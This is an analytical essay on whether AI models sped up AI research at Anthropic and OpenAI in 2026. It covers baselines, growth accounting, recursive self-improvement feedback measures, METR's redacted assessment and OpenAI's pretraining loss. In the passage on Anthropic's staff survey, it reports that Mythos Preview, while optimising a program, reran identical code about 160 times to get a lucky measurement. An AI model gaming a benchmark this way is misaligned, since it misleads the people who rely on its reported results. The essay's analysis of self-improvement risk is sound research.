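Suppose progress gets 40 per cent faster every year. If a company uses a moving baseline, comparing each year with the one before, the ratio will always be 1.4 and never reach 2, however much progress has accelerated overall. Compared with the first year, progress is 1.96 times as fast after two years, 2.7 times after three and 5.4 times after five.

Anthropic's first rule of this kind, the February version, set the threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one (Anthropic, 2026). In April the company clarified that this meant twice the progress in capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers, and replaced the fixed dates with the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. By July it had added a comparison with the fastest rate it had seen without such contributions over at least three generations of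 models.

The choice of period matters because growth in the ECI nearly doubled in 2024, largely thanks to reasoning models. Doubling the earlier rate would require 16.6 points a year, only slightly more than the 15.5 that the field had already reached with little help from AI, whereas doubling the later rate would require 31. Anthropic's use of the fastest rate guards against mistaking a human advance for an effect of automation. But it also gives the company some discretion, because it has to decide when AI's contributions became significant. If that happened in 2025 but the company dates it to 2026, the baseline will already include some of the acceleration it is supposed to help detect.

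A slow baseline can also mislead. Anthropic's score rose by only 7 points in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, or 9.4 points a year. Compared with that rate, progress to Mythos Preview would be 4.7 times as fast, instead of 2.7 times. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, and a one-point error could push the ratio above five.

### What progress would have been without AI

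No one can observe how fast a company would have progressed in 2026 without AI, so the counterfactual rate has to come from a model. Economists have a similar problem when they ask how much of a country's growth came from more workers and machines. Their usual method is growth accounting, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies to AI research:

growth in research effort = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

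L stands for researchers, E for compute used in experiments and K for compute used to run AI assistants. Each g is an input's growth rate on a logarithmic scale, and each S is that input's share of research spending. The shares can serve as weights if companies spend their money where it helps most.

Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on staff and two thirds on experiments. If it doubles its staff and triples its compute for experiments, research effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/3) × 3^(2/3), or about 2.6. An analyst can use past data to estimate how much progress that much effort normally brings. Any progress beyond that may have come from AI.

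The effect on research effort is hard to estimate because AI companies don't publish what share of their spending goes to AI assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. A 100-fold increase in such an input adds about 10 per cent to research effort if the input makes up 2 per cent of spending, and 58 per cent if it makes up 10 per cent.

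The method also can't separate AI's contribution from that of an unusually good human idea, because both raise progress above what staff and compute would predict. An analyst using it in 2024 could easily have credited AI with the gain from reasoning models. Investigators need other evidence about who or what made each improvement, such as internal records of experiments.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

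Cotra uses growth accounting in the other direction, to ask how much AI must have sped up the researchers. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, and that AI is probably the main reason it has stayed fast.

The first step separates methods from compute. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a normal period of progress triples compute and makes methods three times as efficient, so effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such periods into one, for an 81-fold rise. If compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three periods' worth of improvement in one. More generally, if methods normally supply a share s of progress:

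required speed-up in methods = 1 + 1/s

The answer is 3 if methods supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of Anthropic's speed-up and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, the same kind that Kwa used for code and other work:

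pace of new methods = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

She assumes the two inputs matter about equally, so a = 1/2. If experiment compute stays the same, labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires her range of 4 to 9 times as much labour. The result is sensitive to a, as the table shows.

| Labour's exponent a | Labour needed for methods to improve 2× as fast | Labour needed for 3× as fast |
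|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8× | 27× |
| 1/2 | 4× | 9× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| 2/3 | 2.8× | 5.2× |

Cotra's third step is that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. At the old pace, hiring and growth in compute offset this. Progress can continue at the new pace without extra compute only if AI's uplift keeps growing. She guesses that the uplift is now about tenfold, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That would be worth more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate with one another.

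The weakest assumption is that labour can always make up for limited compute. Suppose instead that labour and experiments are equally important but hard to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If experiment compute stays the same and labour rises by a factor of L, methods improve 2L/(L + 1) times as fast. Ten times the labour makes them improve 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labour can't more than double the original rate. In that case, AI could not have made methods improve three times as fast just by speeding up researchers.

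The available data don't settle which assumption is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of a model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got conflicting answers about how well labour can replace compute.

Cotra finds it striking that her tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because her assumptions could have produced an estimate anywhere from about threefold to 27-fold, and staff have overestimated AI's help before.

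Applying the same steps in reverse turns Kwa's estimate from code into an estimate of overall progress. With his labour exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If new methods also arrive 1.8 times as fast, and they supply between half and two thirds of progress, overall progress would be about 40 to 50 per cent faster. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Kwa calculates that uplift would have to reach 3.5 for research to go twice as fast.

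### When the effect feeds back

AI could double a company's rate of progress without causing any further acceleration. A feedback loop requires each gain to help produce further gains. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that a system achieves recursive gain if it helps build a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires recursive gain to continue from one system to the next.

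Faster progress alone doesn't count as recursive self-improvement. If an improvement takes 20 per cent more work than the last one, but the company has bought enough chips to do twice as much work a month, the new improvement will take only 60 per cent as long.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows a measure that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people each infected person infects:

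R = χa/σ

In the ratio R = aχ/σ, a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that increase that remains after testing, review and the rest of the development process, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 10 per cent, 60 per cent of that benefit remains, and further progress becomes 8 per cent harder. Then R = (0.10 × 0.60)/0.08 = 0.75. The effect shrinks with each generation when R is below 1, as it is here, and grows when R is above 1.

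In Burtsev's basic model, more compute speeds up progress without changing R. A rich company could therefore advance very quickly with R below 1, and a slower one could have R above 1 before anyone noticed it accelerating. The time needed to build a new model also limits the feedback. If R is 1.2, an initial gain can grow by at most about 20 per cent per development cycle, however much compute the company has.

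### When growth would sustain itself

Even R above 1 can be temporary, and in practice compute keeps growing, which makes it hard to see what AI could achieve alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore asks whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers, the amount of compute and other outside inputs stayed fixed. Cunningham, Whitfill and their co-authors call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires:

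return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better methods > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of methods' efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. Each time methods become twice as efficient, research effort must also double to keep progress at the same pace. On past data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For self-improvement to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point.

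The economists estimate that AI has fallen short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established any clear uplift from AI. If research effort has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's poll suggests, it has doubled with every 8-point gain, or grown by about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the three factors then gives 0.56.

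Better data could easily change that result. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. The product then rises to about 1.2, and growth would sustain itself. But the fourfold uplift is probably too high, and it applies only to labour. If labour counts for half of research effort, effort has only doubled, which cuts the product to 0.28 on the original assumptions and 0.59 with Ho's rate. The economists also think the gain per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models contribute.

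Even automating all the research would not guarantee self-sustaining growth, because the difficulty of finding improvements may increase faster than AI's ability to find them.

Growth could also stall because AI improves only part of the process. AI may be best at problems where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making existing code run faster, while testing new network designs can require large, expensive training runs. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no compute, total compute would fall by only half, so efficiency would double and then stop rising. For a while, that rise could look just like self-sustaining growth.

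Measurements at one company can also miss feedback that runs through several. Burtsev gives the general condition for companies that learn from one another. If two similar companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own research and 0.4 from the other's advances, neither could sustain the feedback alone, but together they have an R of 1.1, which is enough to sustain it. Published papers, shared software and researchers who change jobs strengthen this link, while secrecy weakens it.

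## Did Anthropic's own models cause its faster progress since late 2025?

The argument over whether Anthropic's models were speeding up its own progress began with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April 2026. The model scored well above the earlier trend on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Eight earlier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, had improved by 13.6 points a year, and Anthropic later placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line for those models. At that rate, the model was about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years).

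The exact lead is uncertain. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on tests of the model, Anthropic says the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few of them were still hard enough to measure the new model well. A different but equally reasonable selection of benchmarks could have made the lead larger or smaller.

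### A jump or a steeper slope?

To check whether progress had sped up, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its record-setting models up to a chosen break point and another from that point to Mythos Preview, then divided the second slope by the first. It tried three break points and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about the system card, gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios.

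| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Much of the difference comes from the time between the break and the new model. Suppose the underlying rate b never changed, and Mythos Preview simply added a jump of J points. The test would then give:

slope ratio = 1 + J ÷ (b × years since the break)

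With J = 5.8 and b = 13.6, the ratio is 2.2 for a break at Opus 4.5, released 134 days before Mythos Preview, and 3.6 for a break at Opus 4.6, released 61 days before. A single jump could therefore produce ratios close to those Anthropic measured, without a lasting change of pace. If the jump were the only change, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 over a full year.

The next models looked like what would follow a jump. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. It was 1.0 point above the old line, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error. At the end of May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 had not advanced beyond Mythos Preview either.

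*Opus 4.7 Part 1* concludes that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its size. The model cost about five times as much to use as earlier ones, so Todd infers that it was about five times as large. His favoured explanations that spring were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that the training run took about 10²⁷ operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that this amount is roughly on the industry's long-run trend, though it may have been above Anthropic's own.

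Opus 4.7 is poor evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic probably did most of the work on Opus 4.7 before its researchers could use Mythos Preview. It is better evidence about Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If they had greatly sped up the research, Opus 4.7 should have been further above the old trend line.

### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic accepted in April that its progress had sped up but denied that AI had doubled the rate. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the advances, who said the models of the time had not helped them significantly. This evidence is the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic gave details of the advances only to selected reviewers.

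Anthropic also said that when it investigated early stories about Mythos Preview, some proved less impressive than they first seemed. In several cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified, and people had mistaken this for an independent discovery. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only on positive claims, so it could find exaggerated successes but not overlooked ones.

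Other evidence makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview could have replaced Anthropic's researchers, but doesn't establish how much it sped them up. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. While trying to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. However, outside testers found that it rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

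Finally, Anthropic estimated that the fourfold uplift its staff reported would less than double the overall speed of progress, because experiments also need compute. It estimated that doubling the speed would take about a 40-fold uplift. Greenblatt thought a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.75 times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, Anthropic's 40-fold figure implies that the same fourfold uplift would make it only about 1.3 times as fast.

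| Uplift to researchers | Speed of progress, Anthropic's estimate | Speed of progress, Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| 4× | 1.3× | 1.75× |
| 12× | 1.6× | 2.7× |
| 40× | 2× | 4.4× |

For the work that produced Mythos Preview, both conversions support Anthropic's conclusion. In February, the median employee reported a twofold uplift from Opus 4.6, which would have made progress only 10 to 30 per cent faster. By November, staff were informally reporting a twelvefold uplift, which would be more than enough to double the pace of progress on Greenblatt's conversion but not enough on Anthropic's. Greenblatt also thought that staff exaggerated, and put the true uplift in the spring at about 1.6 instead of four.

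### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's research from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, RL, training compute, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or the unreleased models.

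METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

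All these figures concern well-specified tasks with clear right answers. METR considers the link between such tasks and broader abilities uncertain, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own record would be the better guide. METR also says Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

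METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and that share applies to the increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, the same share means that AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

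METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI also contributed in late 2025, which partly agrees with what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview in the spring. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR therefore argues that AI is greatly speeding up people who still direct the work.

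The public can't check most of this case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, the redactions also cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause.

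Publishing the evidence might not end the dispute, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These precautions make METR's judgement more trustworthy, but the figure of 80 per cent is still an expert opinion that readers cannot recalculate.

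### Models the public has not used

METR's estimate depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep rising along a steeper line. Including the latest of these raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

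The arithmetic is also weak evidence against a single jump. The 5.8-point jump alone would produce a ratio of about 1.4 after a year, slightly below the bottom of METR's 95 per cent interval. But other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave METR ratios as low as 1.1, so a single jump remains possible.

Anthropic's researchers can use a model for weeks or months before the company announces it. Someone comparing public release dates may therefore wrongly conclude that a model arrived too late to have helped with its successor.

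A private lead could also distort the trend if the chart dated recent models by when they finished training but older ones by when they were released. The distortion is probably small. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, points out that two of the unreleased models share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

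### What Anthropic reported in August

While METR was working, Anthropic published a risk report in which it said that AI had markedly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this wording with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible.

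METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because the uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, even though they fall on opposite sides of the company's threshold of two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the speed of research, and fast research can produce models that are not yet dangerous.

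METR had been harsher about Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. METR also thought the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, which METR believes has since happened.

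Anthropic's public estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before his essay, put it at 1.5 times or more. In early November, the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it had already done so. Few people outside the company had expected such a large speed-up. Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

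### Did large-scale reinforcement learning arrive late?

An entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's assessment came out, offers an explanation in which AI need not have helped at all. The field's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links to reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. nostalgebraist argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which then overtook everyone else and so set the trend for the field. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. The change is visible even in Epoch AI's public index.

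If AI assistance had sped up the field in 2025 on top of the earlier acceleration, the best scores should be rising about four times as fast as before 2024. But nostalgebraist points out that each company sped up only once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. So Anthropic's later acceleration may have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale RL for reasoning.

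This account would explain why the speed-up is smaller when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already made the change during METR's baseline period. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI were at work in late 2025. dprkay notes that one Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a non-AI factor as the explanation, which Anthropic then redacted.

METR's finding about compute doesn't rule out RL as an explanation for the faster progress. Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to RL without increasing the total any faster, or found methods that made large-scale RL work. Anthropic showed METR's team the training compute for each stage, so the team could have checked for a shift in compute. The public version doesn't include those figures.

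Anthropic's continued progress at the faster pace is also weak evidence that its own models are the cause. METR argues that AI became the main reason for the speed after other factors had helped to start it. But the best reasoning models improved at a steady rate on Epoch AI's index from 2024 to September 2026, so a speed-up that began with RL can evidently last. To show that AI has taken over as the cause, METR would need evidence that the earlier gains from RL were fading, and any such evidence is among the material Anthropic withheld.

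The weakness of nostalgebraist's explanation is that it leaves little of the speedup for AI to explain. If RL alone had doubled Anthropic's pace and AI had then multiplied that pace by even 1.5, progress would be three times as fast, which is above METR's interval. So either AI helps much less than Anthropic's staff believe, or RL contributed less than a doubling. It seems most likely that late RL and other human advances explain much of the change up to the spring of 2026, and that AI explains a growing share afterwards. The public evidence isn't enough to determine the proportions, and METR's guess of 80 per cent is the best available estimate mainly because METR saw data that nobody else outside the company has seen.

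OpenAI is the natural comparison, because it has similar models and its researchers use them heavily. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that if AI caused a doubling at Anthropic, a similar effect should be visible at OpenAI. OpenAI's November report shows that researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown about tenfold since July and that lines of code per contributor had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

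Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion. The evidence is weaker because the number of experiments doesn't measure progress. Compute limits how many experiments a company can run, but AI could still help researchers choose better ones. OpenAI's pretraining loss did start to fall much faster in February 2026, although the reasons for that are also disputed.

### A jump with a smaller change of slope

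Mythos Preview could have brought both a jump and a steeper slope, so the choice between them is partly artificial. To test this, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A trend with a jump at Mythos Preview and a slope afterwards 1.63 times the old one fits the data well. If the steeper slope doesn't start until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to learn to use it, the new slope is 1.69 times the old one.

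In these fits, a single large model accounts for some of METR's 1.9, and the lasting acceleration is smaller. With an old rate of about 15 points a year, the forecast gain for the next year is about 25 points if the slope is 1.65 times as steep and 29 if it is 1.9 times as steep. The jump is already included in the starting point and will not recur unless Anthropic makes another unusually large increase in model size.

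dprkay found that recent scores for the Opus models alone rise by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. These trends can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. In April, Opus 4.7 was 4.8 points behind Mythos Preview, a gap that would close in seven to ten months at those rates. Opus scores may be rising faster because Anthropic can train smaller models on the output of Mythos models, in which case they would catch up quickly and then slow down. But dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation, since Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line.

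dprkay's own conclusion is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has reached about twice the old pace only recently. A gradual increase like that would suit an explanation based on AI assistance, which should grow as the models improve. However, with a handful of models and wide margins of error, many lines fit about equally well, and dprkay allows that the apparent pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. Hiring may also have contributed. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment, two mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest.

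### What the doubling implies for a feedback loop

Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, it might not cause further acceleration. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), written for Forethought, breaks the feedback loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

| Stage | What METR's findings suggest | Davidson's change of view |
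|---|---|---|
| Better models → more research labour | About two years' worth of past progress brought a very large gain in labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour → more research effort | Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute | Slightly stronger |
| More effort → better models | Non-AI factors probably made progress easier in late 2025 | A bit stronger |

His view of the first stage depends on how reliable the uplift estimates are. Anthropic's staff reported a twofold uplift in February and a twelvefold uplift in November, which is about 2.6 doublings in nine months. At METR's estimated pace, the AECI rose by about 22 points in that time, so labour doubled with every 8 or 9 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gave a similar estimate earlier, and on its central figures this rate is still too slow for growth to sustain itself. The comparison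 is rough, since the two indexes differ.

On the second stage, Anthropic's experience counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. It can't test Davidson's own, more moderate worry that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. Some methods may work only at larger scales of training, so compute could become a bottleneck later even if it isn't one now. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

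Davidson argues that people who doubt AI's role still have to explain the acceleration. Unless hiring or compute for experiments rose sharply, if AI did not provide much more labour, ordinary research must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third stage instead.

There may be another exception if the late-RL explanation is right. Anthropic would then have been repeating an advance that OpenAI had already shown to be possible, and its research may have been unusually productive because it was catching up. A company can't expect the same return on its effort once it leads the field. If so, the acceleration should change our view of the third stage less than Davidson suggests. He regards the evidence as moderate and thinks it could still go either way.

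### Data that would decide between the explanations

Late RL and AI assistance lead to different expectations about things Anthropic could measure or has already measured.

| Evidence | If RL arrived late | If AI is now the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| RL's share of training compute, month by month | Rises sharply before the gains appear | Need not change much |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | No faster improvement | Probably improves faster too |
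| Progress at companies that adopted RL earlier | No second speed-up | A second speed-up as AI tools improve |
| AECI trend in 2027 | Steady, or slowing as RL uses up its room to grow | Still faster, unless ideas get harder to find as quickly |
| Research by teams without the newest models | Slows only a little | Slows a lot |

The last row describes the closest thing to a direct counterfactual test. Anthropic could pick research teams at random, withhold its newest models from them for a month or two, and compare their results with those of other teams. The comparison would have to count useful improvements to training, since lines of code and finished tasks can increase without any effect on progress. It would also understate AI's total contribution, because the teams would still have older models and could learn from colleagues with newer ones. Few managers would volunteer their teams,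 because Anthropic is racing other companies.

The first two rows need no new experiment, because some of the evidence that could decide the matter already exists. Anthropic showed METR its training compute for each stage and a range of pretraining data. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena this evidence. Less drastically, Anthropic could publish only the dates on which its RL spending and pretraining methods changed. If RL's share of compute had leveled off by early 2026 while progress kept speeding up, late RL would be a much weaker explanation.

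## Was OpenAI's sudden fall in pretraining loss in 2026 a breakthrough or delayed work coming through?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses that METR charted, which measure base models on OpenAI's own code. Anthropic had shown figures of this kind only to METR. Base models have not yet gone through RL, so any change in these losses has to come from pretraining.

OpenAI tests on private code because a model predicts text too well if it was trained on that text. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation among that model's developers, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase their best held-out test. The team joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", where the monorepo is the single repository that holds all of the company's code.

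overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the right token, which is e^(−loss).

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
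| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to base shared safety standards on loss. Under his proposal, each company would agree not to train past a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He accepted that competitors would learn more about OpenAI's position from the figures, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

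### How sharp was the change?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before the speed-up and by 0.156 a year after it. Their fit left out an unreleased model with a still lower loss. METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up from about seven times to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

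The ratio is high partly because the earlier rate was low. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023). At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, a drop that size would take more than three and a half years. The earlier rate therefore averages one early drop with a long plateau.

Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, was an exception and scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier. If the 0.76 model dates from about September 2026, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year from GPT-4 onwards. The rate since February 2026 is three to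 four times that average, which is still fast but well below seven times.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One possible source is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokeniser splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 900. A model that uses the old tokeniser and has a loss of 0.91 per token has a total loss of 910 on the file. If a later model uses the new tokeniser and predicts the whole file equally well, its loss per token will be 910 ÷ 900, or 1.01. If uncorrected, this change would hide real progress in 2024 and make the earlier slope look too flat. But it wouldn't produce a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

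The test also covers only code, so a model can improve on it by training on more code. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) gives the choice of how much code to include as an example of the "fairly boring work" behind gains in pretraining. In their own experiments, Patel and Han compared models on benchmarks instead, because loss on a fixed text doesn't fairly compare models trained on different data. A newer model may also have an advantage if its training text covers software libraries that appear in the test.

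OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. This matters less than it would in a survey, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually difficult file raises all their losses. A small sample could still be unrepresentative of code in general. On Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact. That seems right, since several successive models improved and OpenAI was producing new mathematics with them, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain.

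### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it. A common form is:

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

C is effective compute. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because even a perfect model can't reliably predict, for example, which of several equally good variable names a programmer chose. The rest of the loss shrinks as C grows, at a rate set by α.

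For example, suppose E is 0.5 and α is 0.15, which is close to the value implied by the experiments behind Chinchilla scaling. A tenfold increase in effective compute would then lower GPT-4's loss of 0.91 by 0.12. The next two tenfold increases would lower it by 0.08 and 0.06. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should therefore fall by less each year.

OpenAI's loss instead fell suddenly in 2026. This fits the formula only if effective compute grew unusually fast that year, or if OpenAI had not previously been using its progress to lower the loss.

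With these values, the same formula implies that the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took roughly 21 times as much effective compute. An older version of the law, with no E and an α of 0.05, gives about 37 times. Neither version was fitted to OpenAI's code, so the true figure could be well outside this range.

### Two years of research in one model

Ordinary progress could produce an increase of that size in about two years. If methods become three times as efficient and training compute grows 4.1-fold each year, as earlier estimates suggest, effective compute rises about 150-fold in two years. So the size of the fall is compatible with gw's explanation, which is that a two-year backlog of human research came through. gw thinks METR was wrong to leave this explanation out of its analysis.

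A company's pretraining loss can stay flat for years while its methods improve. A more efficient method lets the company train either a better model for the same money or an equally good one for less. A company with hundreds of millions of users has a strong reason to prefer small models that are cheap to run.

The plateau from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 fits this account but doesn't show why OpenAI's loss stopped falling. gw treats the failure to scale as common knowledge, but GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could lower the loss with a larger model in early 2025. A more careful account is that OpenAI could train such a model but could not yet make one worth running for most purposes.

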